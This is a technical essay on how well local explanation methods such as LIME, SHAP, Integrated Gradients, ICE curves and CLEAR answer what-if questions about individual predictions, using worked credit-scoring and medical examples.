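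The trade-off between width and accuracy does not always hold, so an analyst who cares only about accuracy cannot simply choose a tiny width. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, explained a random forest trained on wine data. With a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero, which would lead a reader to conclude that none of the features has any effect. Widths of 0.75 and 100 ranked the features differently. At 0.1, nearly all the weight was on the explained input itself, and a single point does not determine a slope. *OptiLIME* had already identified a second cause, the ridge penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero and dominates the fit when the weights are very small.

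For images, LIME's default width is so small that the sampled copies get almost no weight. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) calculates the weights for an image with 20 patches and the default width of 0.25. A copy with one patch masked has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one with half its patches masked about 10⁻⁷⁰. LIME masks each patch with probability one half, so only about 2 in 100,000 random copies have at most one patch masked. Two runs with 16,384 samples each, differing only in the random seed, produced clearly different explanations of the same image.

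These copies are also far from the original. Tan and colleagues found that copies of ImageNet photographs were, on average, about 70 per cent as far from the original as an image whose pixel values are all zero. The weighting can reduce the influence of distant samples, but it cannot add the missing nearby ones.

Both S-LIME and GLIME therefore draw their samples at the desired distance. A very small width then no longer breaks the method, and as the width shrinks, the coefficients for a smooth model approach the true slopes at the explained input. For a random forest, whose output is flat between jumps, they approach zero. Gaudel and colleagues call these coefficients mathematically consistent but useless and suggest a larger width in such cases, so the user still has to choose one.

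In *MASALA*, Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues argue that no single neighbourhood width suits all inputs, so the user doesn't choose one in their method. It divides each feature's range into stretches on which the model's predictions follow roughly a straight line, then fits the surrogate for an input to the training cases that share its stretch on every feature. The method still needs a distance threshold to find the stretches, though they report that the result is less sensitive to it. They tested fidelity only at the explained inputs, 20 per dataset, so their results don't show whether the surrogate is right about changed inputs.

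### How researchers choose the width now

Zhao, Huang and colleagues wrote in *BayLIME* (2020) that no effective way existed to find the best kernel settings. The best available strategy was to try several and see whether the explanations made sense. This favours explanations the analyst already expected, so one that shows something surprising about the model may be discarded.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled on a method for choosing the width. Stadler and colleagues use the default to illustrate their approach and consider it difficult, if not impossible, to specify a reasonable width when the shape of the model is unclear. They add that a model may be nearly linear in one area and sharply curved in another, so experience with one applicant does not carry over to the next. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, list the width among the sensitive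 settings that users have to tune, and describe OptiLIME's search as computationally intensive. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a width of 0.1 throughout "to preserve locality", with 200 samples per input. Gaudel and colleagues got only zeros on the wine data at that width, although whether it is too small depends on how far apart the samples lie.

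In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) treat locality as part of the user's question. The user specifies how local the explanation should be through a setting that determines how closely the samples cluster around the explained input. This is a clearer way to think about the width, but it assumes that the user can translate "£2,000 more income" into a value for that setting.

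Shrestha and colleagues tried six kernel widths. For a neural network trained on wine data, LIME's typical error (the root mean squared difference in probability) was 0.064 at a width of 0.1, 0.499 at the default and 0.811 at a width of 4. However, they drew the test samples with the same width as the kernel, so those for the widest kernel extend forty times as far from the input as those for the narrowest. The low error at 0.1 is therefore not a strong argument for narrow kernels, because it applies to a small set of inputs and someone who wants to make a larger change cannot rely on it.

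### An average score describes where the samples lie

Researchers usually report fidelity as a single average. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, computes R² on the altered inputs around each test case and averages the results over all test cases. Another weakness is that, as far as Han and colleagues know, LIME implementations do not set aside separate samples for testing, so a surrogate can overfit the samples it was built from.

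Burger tested how well such an average describes the area close to the explained input. In the first of three experiments, he trained a neural network on 2,000 points from a two-dimensional half-moons dataset. He chose 50 inputs near the border between the classes, where the network's probability for one class was between 0.49 and 0.51. He drew 3,000 samples around each input from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, fitted a logistic surrogate to them, and evaluated the surrogate on 4,500 new samples from the same distribution.

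| Distance from the explained input | Share of evaluation samples | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| All samples | 100% | 0.0536 |

The squared error close to the input was about twice the overall figure. Taking square roots gives a typical gap of 0.33 between the two probabilities in the inner zone and 0.23 overall. The result was almost the same whether the surrogate learned from the network's probabilities or only from its yes-or-no decisions. Burger also compared each surrogate with a constant prediction. The surrogate's squared error was on average 74 per cent lower than the constant's over all samples, but only 26 per cent lower in the inner zone.

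The overall score is correct as a description of all the samples. If the zones are A₁ to A_K, then

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu(A_k)\, D_k,$$

where μ(A_k) is the share of samples in a zone and D_k is the mean squared error there. A zone with 4.3 per cent of the samples has 4.3 per cent of the influence on the score. In fact, the overall score of 0.0536 puts no limit at all on the error in the inner zone. If the surrogate were perfect everywhere else, the inner error could be as high as 0.0536/0.043 = 1.25, and a squared difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1 anyway.

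With ten features instead of two, the same normal distribution would put fewer than two samples in a billion within 0.3 of the input, so even a very large evaluation sample would contain none. The direction of Burger's result is less general, because he chose inputs next to a curved border, where a surrogate with a straight border has most difficulty. A tangent to a smooth model would instead be most accurate close to the input. Either pattern could produce the same average score.

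The average error over all samples does limit the average error on a smaller set if that set contains a large enough share of the samples. For inputs made of yes-or-no features, Koriche and colleagues prove that the average error over inputs with the same surrogate value as the explained input is at most $(1+e^{-c})^k$ times the overall error, where k is the maximum number of features in the surrogate and c controls how closely the samples cluster. This factor is one divided by the share of samples that leave k given features unchanged. For two features and c = 1 it is 1.87, compared with about 23 for Burger's inner zone.

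This guarantee requires a surrogate that matches the target model exactly at the explained input. LIME's surrogates do not have to match it there, and Koriche and colleagues found that they sometimes achieved a lower overall error as a result, because the regression could fit the other samples better. An analyst who compares two explanations by their average error might therefore prefer the one that is wrong about the applicant's current score.

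### The no-free-lunch theorem

A better choice of neighbourhood cannot remove the problem altogether, because a surrogate that is simpler than the target model must fail somewhere. Han and colleagues state this as a "no free lunch" theorem. Let ℓ(f, g, x) be the loss at input x, for instance the absolute difference between the two outputs. The theorem uses the best worst-case loss that any surrogate in the class G can achieve over all inputs:

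$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G}\; \max_{x}\; \ell(f, g, x).$$

If an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε everywhere in one neighbourhood of the explained input, then its largest loss in some other neighbourhood of that input is at least d(f, G).

The new neighbourhood in the proof is the straight line from the explained input to the input where g* has its largest loss. The largest loss on this line is therefore the largest loss of g* over all inputs. It is at least d(f, G), the smallest maximum loss that any surrogate in the class can achieve over all inputs.

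For f(u) = u³ with u between −1 and 1, the best straight line in this sense is 0.75u. Its largest error is 0.25, so d(f, G) = 0.25. The tangent at 0 is the flat line g = 0, which is accurate to within 0.001 for u between −0.1 and 0.1. Between 0 and 1, its largest error is 1, well above the 0.25 that the theorem guarantees.

So a high score on one neighbourhood does not show that a surrogate is accurate on all of them, unless the class G contains a model close to f everywhere. If f and the surrogates are all linear, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem imposes no restriction. It also imposes none in practice when d(f, G) is smaller than the reader's chosen tolerance.

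The theorem does not specify how far away the failure is. The new neighbourhood may extend to the other end of the input space, where no applicant would ever be, and the surrogate may be accurate across most of it. In the example, the flat line stays within 0.1 of the curve for almost half of the interval from 0 to 1. The theorem also does not compare g* with other surrogates on the new neighbourhood. Han and colleagues summarise it as showing that no method can be optimal across all neighbourhoods, which is somewhat different from what they prove. The u³ example is consistent with their summary, though, because each spread has a different best slope.

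The theorem allows a surrogate to be accurate on the inputs a reader cares about. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile unless one first specifies a neighbourhood. For the applicant who asks about earning up to £2,000 more, that neighbourhood is every version of her application with an income from £30,000 to £32,000 and everything else unchanged. LIME's samples almost never fall in it, because they usually vary many entries at once.

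## Can Shapley values and other attributions answer what-if questions?

A feature attribution is a number meant to express how much a feature contributed to one prediction. Attributions look much like LIME's coefficients, and people use them for similar purposes. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) mentions rejected loan applicants who want to contest or reverse the decision. But the two best-known attribution methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the applicant with a reference input or distribution, the *baseline*, which may be very different from her. That comparison generally does not show how another £2,000 of income would change her score.

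### What the numbers add up to

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing revenue among the players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the amount to divide is the gap between the applicant's score and the average score over the baseline, often a sample of the training data. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep the applicant's values and all others take values from the baseline. With d features, the SHAP value of feature j is

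$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The Shapley value of feature j is the average change in output when feature j switches from the baseline to the applicant's value, over all orders in which the features could switch. The Shapley values of all features add up to f(x0) − E[f(X)], where X is drawn from the baseline distribution.

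The credit model from the earlier example is f(u, v) = 0.40 + 0.10u − 0.02u² + 0.05uv. Suppose the baseline is a single person with a credit limit £2,000 lower than the applicant's and a credit history two years shorter. That person scores 0.32 and the applicant scores 0.40. If the baseline's limit is changed to the applicant's first, the score rises by 0.08, and the longer history then adds nothing. If the history is changed first, the score falls by 0.20, and the higher limit then adds 0.28. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two orders, which gives 0.18 for the limit and −0.10 for the history.

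The two values add up to the gap of 0.08. But at the applicant's current limit, the model's score does not depend on her credit history. The −0.10 comes from the other person's lower limit, where a longer history reduces the score.

Kernel SHAP, the version that works for any model, finds these values by fitting a surrogate. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, write it as a weighted linear regression, in which

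$$g(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j \in S} \phi_j$$

approximates v(S). As in LIME for text, each feature is either present or absent, so the surrogate has no slope per pound. The weights depend on how many features are present and take no account of how far the substituted values are from the applicant's own.

Integrated Gradients needs a differentiable model, such as a neural network, and usually a single baseline input x′. It averages the model's slope for feature j along the straight line from the baseline to the explained input and multiplies the result by the difference in that feature. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) gives the formula as

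$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha.$$

These values add up to f(x) − f(x′). In the credit example they are also 0.18 and −0.10, but the two methods can disagree for other models.

Even for a linear model, the sign of an attribution can differ from the direction of the feature's effect. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that a feature's SHAP value in such a model is its coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the baseline average. If the bank's model adds 0.1 points per £1,000 and the average income is £36,750, the applicant with £30,000 gets −0.675 for income, though earning more would raise her score. Someone who knows the average can recover the slope of 0.1 by dividing −0.675 by −6.75, but only because the model is linear.

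### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for richer models, no way of interpreting the attributions can reliably recover the model's behaviour near the explained input. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to f(x0) − E[f(X)]. It is *linear* if, for any model that is a sum of one-feature functions, f(x) = Σ fⱼ(xⱼ), it gives feature j the same attribution as it would for fⱼ alone.

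With a single feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to the applicant's score minus the average score over the baseline. Suppose the baseline is four people with incomes of £15,000, £27,000, £39,000 and £66,000, and there are three possible models. Model A adds 0.1 points per £1,000 at every income. Model B matches model A up to £32,000 and is flat above that. Model C gives the four baseline incomes the same scores as model A, but its score decreases as income rises from £28,000 to £32,000.

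| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at £28,000 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Score at £30,000 (the applicant) | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Score at £32,000 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Average score over the baseline | 6.275 | 5.25 | 6.275 |
| Attribution of income | −0.675 | +0.35 | −0.675 |

Any change of up to £2,000 has the same effect in models A and B, but their attributions have opposite signs. Models A and C have the same attribution and give the applicant the same score, but a rise of £2,000 adds 0.2 points in one and subtracts 0.2 in the other.

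The proof generalises this construction. If two models behave differently near the explained input, one model can be altered further from that input until its attribution equals the other's. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because in a sum of one-feature functions, changing one function changes only that feature's attribution.

To state the theorem, suppose the question is whether the score rises with income around the applicant. A reader applies some rule that turns the attributions into a yes or a no, possibly with an element of chance. The rule's sensitivity is its probability of a correct yes, for the model on which that probability is lowest. Its specificity is the same for a correct no. Then

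$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

If the rule returns yes for model A with probability p, it must also return yes for model C with probability p, because the attributions are identical. So its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p. A reader who ignores the attributions and answers yes with probability p does just as well.

### What the theorem leaves open

Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the baseline has some weight outside the range of changes in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough for a model to change outside that range without changing near the applicant. Neural networks easily satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. If we know that the model's score never falls as income rises, we know the direction of the effect for the applicant, but her attribution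 could still have either sign, as it does for models A and B.

The theorem concerns the worst case. A rule could be right about most models that banks use and still have the sensitivity and specificity of a guess, because the class contains a model like C. However, the sign can also mislead for simple models that were not designed to deceive.

*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of the polynomial x₁ − x₂² at the input (16, 4). If the baseline values of x₂ are spread evenly between 2 and 5, the SHAP value of x₂ is −3. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, it is +12. The model's slope for x₂ at this input is −8 in both cases, so only the first SHAP value has the same sign as the slope, and only by chance.

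The theorem does not cover methods that lack one of the two properties. The gradient, for example, is not complete, and it is right by definition for an infinitesimally small change. The theorem also does not cover LIME or newer methods such as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which ranks the components of a language model by comparing their scores with one another. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing in that method, so the scores have no meaningful total. Methods outside the theorem can still give wrong answers. LIME, for example, has problems with its kernel width that are unrelated to completeness.

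### How attributions did in experiments

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on neural networks trained on real data. Using SHAP or Integrated Gradients to infer how the networks behaved was about as accurate as random guessing. This result matters more in practice than the theorem, because nobody had built the networks to defeat the methods.

A study of bladder cancer is more favourable to SHAP, at least for trends across many patients. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) trained a boosted-tree model on 435 patients to predict whether the cancer would return. For seven features, doctors agree on which direction is worse. The researchers moved one feature at a time to the next worse value in the data, kept everything else the same, and checked whether the predicted risk fell. They also computed the correlation between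 each feature's values and its SHAP values.

| Feature made worse | Cases in which predicted risk fell | Correlation of feature and SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | −0.66 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | −0.85 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | −0.78 |
| Age | 40.0% | +0.34 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | +0.87 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | +0.84 |
| Recurrence rate | 7.6% | +0.78 |

The correlation is negative for exactly the three features where a worse value usually lowered the predicted risk. The likely reason is that sicker patients received more aggressive treatment. A data scientist who plotted SHAP values against tumour stage would therefore have noticed that the model had learned the effect backwards. The usual chart of average importance would not have shown this, because it omits the sign.

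For an individual patient, the trend is much less reliable. The correlation for the number of tumours is strongly positive, but an increase lowered the predicted risk in almost a fifth of cases. For age, this happened in two fifths of cases. Some features have no overall direction. In a simulation in *φ-Table* (2025), many of the features that SHAP ranked as most important showed no clear positive or negative effect, for instance because the response was symmetric around a middle value.

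### The case for SHAP

Defenders of SHAP can accept all of this, because the method was designed to divide up a prediction, not to forecast changes. In the example with one feature, the applicant's score is 0.675 below the baseline average under both model A and model C. This answers why she scored lower than other people, but a reader who turns it into a claim about the effect of £2,000 more income makes an error. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) also distinguishes explaining a prediction relative to a background distribution, as SHAP does, from explaining a move from one input to another.

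The Shapley formula is also arguably the right way to divide a total among features, because it is the only formula that satisfies a short list of requirements. Among them are that the shares add up to the total and that features with identical roles get identical shares. A list of slopes does not divide the total in this way. An auditor who wants to know which entries account for an unusually low score needs such a division.

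Even so, the division depends on choices that a reader may not know about. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two common versions. Interventional SHAP values concern how the prediction changes if a feature takes its baseline value while the others stay the same. Conditional SHAP values concern how the expected prediction changes once someone learns the feature's value. A feature the model never uses can therefore get a share if it is correlated with one the model does use. The two versions agree only if the features are independent. Neither gives the effect of a £2,000 rise, although the interventional version comes close to giving the effect of changing the applicant's income to a baseline value, which is a much larger change.

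### Moving the baseline closer

If distant baselines cause the trouble, an obvious remedy is to use nearby ones. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues do this in Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives each baseline case z a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), which shrinks as its distance D from the explained input grows. The values then add up to the applicant's score minus the average score of people like her.

Their first example is a model with two features whose output is 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise. With x₂ = 2, the output jumps from −4 to 8 as x₁ passes zero. SHAP and LIME give x₁ the same attribution at every point on one side of the jump. With Neighbourhood SHAP, the attribution shrinks as the distance from the jump grows. This is useful for what-if questions because a small attribution then suggests that a small change in x₁ will not reach the jump.

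But a nearby baseline does not turn an attribution into a slope. For one feature and a smooth model, let δ be the difference between a neighbour's value and the applicant's. The attribution is approximately

$$f(x_0) - \mathbb{E}[f(x_0+\delta)] \approx -f'(x_0)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta] - \tfrac{1}{2}f''(x_0)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^2].$$

If the neighbours lie evenly on both sides of the applicant, E[δ] is zero and the slope has no effect on the attribution. A model that adds 0.1 points per £1,000 and one that subtracts 0.1 then both get an attribution of zero. In the credit example, with neighbours whose limits are £1,000 higher or lower and who have the same credit history, the attribution of the limit is 0.40 − 0.38 = 0.02. This reflects the slight bend in the curve, not the slope of 0.10. A rising model gets a positive attribution if most neighbours have lower values than the applicant, and a negative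 one if most have higher values.

The theorem also still technically applies. Neighbourhood SHAP keeps the Shapley properties, and its weights never reach zero, so some of the baseline always lies outside the range in question. This matters less in practice than before. If the outputs are probabilities and only 1 per cent of the weight is outside the range, changing the model there can change a one-feature attribution by at most 0.01. The missing slope is a more serious problem, because it would remain even if all the weights outside the range were set to zero.

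The user also has to choose σ, as with LIME's kernel width. A very large σ gives ordinary SHAP, and all the attributions shrink towards zero as σ does. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the attributions over a range of σ, which needs no further runs of the model because only the weights change.

Another option is to use the changed input as the baseline. Completeness then guarantees that the attributions add up to the exact difference between the two scores. However, computing them requires running the model on the changed input, and that run alone answers the what-if question. The attributions add a division of the change among several features, which *Aumann-SHAP* computes using all the intermediate inputs between the original and the changed one.

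Such a division is not a forecast of what part of the change would do on its own. In the credit example, increasing the limit by £5,000 and the history by two years raises the score from 0.40 to 0.90. The Shapley formula gives each feature 0.25, but either change alone would leave the score at 0.40.

If the baseline is only close to the changed input, the division is approximate. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves that, for Integrated Gradients, an upper limit on the error falls as the baseline gets closer to the intended one. The proof assumes that the model's slopes are bounded and do not change faster than a fixed rate, so this limit has the same practical drawback as the bound from curvature.

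### What a reader has to know about the model

Since 2025, researchers have asked what extra knowledge would make attributions useful. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) assume the reader knows what type of model the bank uses and what it predicts for the applicant. They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some combination of predictions for other people that the reader would otherwise consider possible.

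By this standard, interventional SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. They depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can keep these outputs fixed and still give any predictions for a finite sample of other people. A tree of limited depth has too few branches to do this, so SHAP is informative for such trees. Gradients become informative once there is a limit on how fast the slope can change. If the models can be arbitrarily complex, collecting any finite number of additional explanations does not help.

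Under this standard, an explanation counts as informative even if it rules out very little, so passing the test does not make it useful. The standard also counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty, so a reader who has reason to think that wildly irregular models are unlikely may still learn something from an explanation that fails. Günther and colleagues consider uninformative explanations a useful heuristic for exploring data or debugging code. Their results nevertheless support a complaint in the blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) that the guarantees hold in simple cases where explanations are least necessary.

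SHAP values support what-if statements mainly for additive models, which are sums of one-feature functions. In these models, the SHAP value of age is the age function minus its average, so the SHAP value at 53 minus the SHAP value at 43 is exactly the change in the prediction. Finding this change requires a plot of SHAP values for people of different ages, not just a single SHAP value.

With other models, such a plot can suggest a change in the wrong direction. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, show one for a model that predicts heart disease. Among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, the SHAP value of age rises with age, which suggests that the patient would have a higher predicted risk if they were older. But increasing only the patient's age lowers the predicted risk. The SHAP values of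 other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, and the plot for age does not show them.

The proposed remedy is to print an error range on the plot. For every patient in a box around the explained one, the software varies age alone and records the change in the prediction. The largest and smallest changes form an envelope around the curve of SHAP values. If the envelope is narrow, the model is close to additive in that box, and a doctor can read the curve as an approximate what-if statement. If it is wide, the doctor can't use the curve to judge what would happen at another age. The envelope requires many extra runs of the model, and those runs, rather than the SHAP values, establish whether the what-if reading is safe.

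## How can one check a particular change?

The surest way to check a what-if statement is to run the target model on the changed input. In the credit example, an analyst who wants to know how a £1,500 higher limit would affect the score enters that limit, leaves the rest of the application unchanged and gets 0.505, which replaces the surrogate's estimate of 0.55. Running the model directly avoids approximation error, needs no kernel width or tolerance, and works as well for large changes as for small ones, but it has to use the version of the model that made the original decision.

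But each query covers only one input. The applicant cannot infer from the 0.505 what would happen at £1,400, or if they also had an extra year of credit history. If ten features could each take five values, there would be almost ten million combinations. A surrogate summarises many changes in a few numbers, which can help the applicant choose which changes to query.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether explanations could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase a neural network's output. LIME and the gradient did much better than random guessing on some tabular datasets, but not in many other cases, and on images every method was close to guessing. An analyst who can run the model should therefore test any change an explanation suggests before anyone acts on it.

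### People who cannot run the model

A loan applicant usually receives a decision and perhaps an explanation, but no access to the model. She cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it covers the change she has in mind. If two models agree on all 5,000 of LIME's artificial applications, LIME produces the same surrogate for both, but the models may still disagree about her application if her income were £2,000 higher.

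The gradient has the same problem even for models that are almost linear. Günther and colleagues consider straight lines with tiny wiggles added. A wiggle can be steep even if it is too small to matter for any score, so the gradient at the applicant's exact input could be anything. They suggest supplementing explanations with information about how stable the model is. If the bank guaranteed that a £1,000 change in income never moves the score by more than 0.15 points, the applicant with a score of 5.6 would know, even without the surrogate, that earning £2,000 more would leave her score between 5.3 and 5.9.

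Applicants could also pool their decisions and explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study whether such a group, or an auditor with the same information, could find out how many of the explanations are inaccurate. In their framework, each explanation consists of a simple classifier and the region where it is supposed to match the model, and it can be checked only against other people who fall inside that region. They prove that the number of cases needed for the audit can grow roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population in the smallest region.

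That share can be tiny. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in a different class from the other two. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or covers a region containing at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is less than one person in a billion.

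This is a worst-case result about estimating the overall share of bad explanations. A single applicant with a nearly identical file and an unexpected score could show that one explanation is wrong somewhere. But LIME does not state the region its explanation covers, so the bank could reply that the explanation was never meant to cover that person. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only solution is to give an auditor more access to the model. An applicant with one question would only need the bank to run her changed application through the model.

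### Changing one feature at a time

Someone who can run the model can move one feature through a range of values and keep the others fixed. The outputs form an *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve, which Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. They draw one curve for each case in a dataset, because an average over all cases can be misleading. In one of their simulations, a feature lowers the outcome by 5 per unit for about half the cases and raises it by 5 for the rest. The average curve is nearly flat, so the feature seems to have no effect, even though the individual curves rise or fall.

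An analyst can check a surrogate by drawing its line on the same chart as the applicant's curve. In the credit example, the chart shows that the two are 0.05 apart at £1,580, so the analyst doesn't need to know the formula for f. Curves for ten features with 20 values each take 200 runs of the model, compared with the 5,000 that LIME uses by default for one explanation. But each curve is exact only at the values tested, and the output of a tree ensemble can jump between them.

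ICE curves do not show the effect of joint changes, because the term 0.05uv is zero on both of the applicant's curves. If the model were a sum of one-feature functions, she could combine the two curves:

$$f(u,v) = f(u,0) + f(0,v) - f(0,0).$$

For a limit £1,000 lower and a history one year longer, this gives 0.28 + 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.28, but the model's score is 0.23.

Other people's curves can reveal such a problem. In an additive model, all curves for a feature have the same shape and differ only in height. In the credit model, the curve for the limit has a slope of 0.10 at the applicant's present limit, but 0.20 for someone with the same limit and two more years of history. Goldstein and colleagues found a similar difference in a random forest that predicts house prices in Boston. The age of the homes in an area had almost no effect up to about 60. Above that, greater age lowered the predicted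 price in some areas and raised it in others, which tended to be areas where homes had more rooms. An analyst who sees this should test changes to both features together.

### Repeated evaluation instead of attributions

Bilodeau and colleagues propose a brute-force approach for cases where attributions are unreliable: define the question precisely, then run the model as many times as the answer requires. They work this out for the question of whether a feature has any effect. The analyst draws n random values of the feature from a range of width δ, runs the model on each, and concludes that the feature matters if the output ever changes. If the feature has no effect, the test never gives a false alarm. If it changes the output by at least ε somewhere in the range, the test detects this with probability

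$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

where L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. The limit on the rate matters because an output that differs by ε at one value must also differ at nearby values, so the random draws have a reasonable chance of hitting one of them.

Suppose that L is 1, the feature changes by up to 5 per cent, and an effect of 1 per cent counts. For one feature, the formula gives a 92 per cent chance of detection after five runs. For ten features that change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance of over 90 per cent requires roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. An analyst who does not know L cannot calculate the chance of detection, but a single changed output still proves that the feature matters.

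For questions about one feature, running the model on changed inputs can take much less computation than calculating an attribution. In their experiments on tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues found the correct answers by running the networks on 20 copies of each input, with one feature moved by up to 10 per cent of its range. Their SHAP values for the same networks used 500 sampled feature subsets and 100 background cases, or up to 50,000 combinations per input, and performed close to random guessing.

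### CLEAR

CLEAR, the method of White and d'Avila Garcez, uses both a surrogate and direct queries to the model to find how much a feature would have to change to flip the decision. It then reports the difference between the two answers.

1. For each feature, it moves away from the explained input in regular steps, with all other features fixed, and runs the model until the class changes. This gives the true change needed.
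2. It generates 50,000 artificial inputs and runs the model on them.
3. It selects about 200 of them, balanced between the classes, that extend from the explained input to just beyond the decision boundary.
4. It fits a regression that passes through the explained input and may include squares and products of features.
5. It solves the regression equation for the value of each feature at which the class would change.
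6. It reports the gap between this estimate and the true change as the *fidelity error*.

The user can then adjust the regression and repeat the process, or add the true boundary points to the data with ten times the normal weight.

In one example, a neural network gave a patient a 0.69 probability of diabetes. According to the regression, glucose would have to fall by 0.512 (on a rescaled axis) to bring the probability down to 0.5. The search gave a fall of 0.557, so the fidelity error was 0.045.

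The errors were larger in White and d'Avila Garcez's sample report for another patient, whose probability was 0.72.

| Feature | Present value | Boundary according to the regression | True boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.24 | −0.72 | −1.08 |
| Body mass index | 0.65 | −0.73 | −0.89 |
| Age | 0.36 | −0.74 | −0.92 |

The regression put the boundary too close for all three features. If the patient's glucose fell only to the regression's boundary, the network would still predict diabetes.

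White and d'Avila Garcez compared CLEAR with LIME on five datasets. The table gives the percentage of estimates with a fidelity error below 0.25.

| Method | Adult | Iris | Pima | Credit | Breast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 80 | 80 | 57 | 39 | 54 |
| CLEAR, boundary points added | 80 | 99.8 | 77 | 55 | 81 |
| LIME | 26 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 14 |

The first row is the fairer comparison, because in the second, CLEAR fits its regression to the same boundary points it is tested on. CLEAR still does far better than LIME on every dataset. White and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that LIME was not designed for this task, though they gave it more samples than usual, switched off the binning and tried several kernel widths.

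On the credit data, most of CLEAR's own estimates missed by more than 0.25 without the added points, though CLEAR reports these errors to the user. Its search changes one feature at a time, so a small fidelity error does not establish that the regression is right about joint changes. Once the search has found the true boundary for a feature, the regression is no longer needed to locate it, but the gap between the regression's estimate and the true boundary is useful evidence about the regression's other answers.

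### What a fidelity score says about one input

A high R² is weak evidence that an explanation is right about a particular change. In one experiment on the Adult data, White and d'Avila Garcez did not force CLEAR's regression through the explained input. Its average adjusted R² was 0.97 and it put 98 per cent of cases in the right class, but only 59 per cent of its boundary estimates were within 0.25. On the credit data, LIME had an average R² of about 0.7 and put over 94 per cent of cases in the right class, but only 12 per cent of its boundary estimates were within 0.25. Its output was off by 0.08 at the explained input itself, enough to cause large errors in the estimated boundary.

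An analyst can use the surrogate's errors on held-out samples, which it was not fitted to, to put a probabilistic limit on its error for a new sample from the same distribution. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026) describes this calculation, called conformal prediction. Suppose the analyst sorts the errors on 199 held-out samples and notes the 190th smallest. The error on a new random sample is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the order, so the probability that it is no larger than the noted value is at least 190/200, or 95 per cent.

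A high score does not guarantee that the surrogate is right about the applicant's change. She did not pick the change at random, and it alters one entry of her application, while LIME's random samples usually alter many. If her changed application resembles the other 5 per cent, the error could be of any size. A low score does not show that the surrogate is wrong about her change either, since a surrogate that fits badly overall may still be right in this case.

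Burger recommends reporting the overall score along with the error at the explained input and in the regions that matter for the intended use. For the applicant, an analyst would compare the surrogate with the model at incomes between £30,000 and £32,000, with everything else unchanged. The model's predictions over that range are a section of her ICE curve. Readers can rarely tell from a score's name what it covers. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sorted the evaluation metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and found no consensus on which ones to use.

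### Intervals around coefficients

Some methods give each coefficient an uncertainty interval, such as "0.10, plus or minus 0.01". The interval describes how precisely the software has located the best-fitting line. It does not show that the effect of another £1,000 on the model's score is almost certainly between 0.09 and 0.11.

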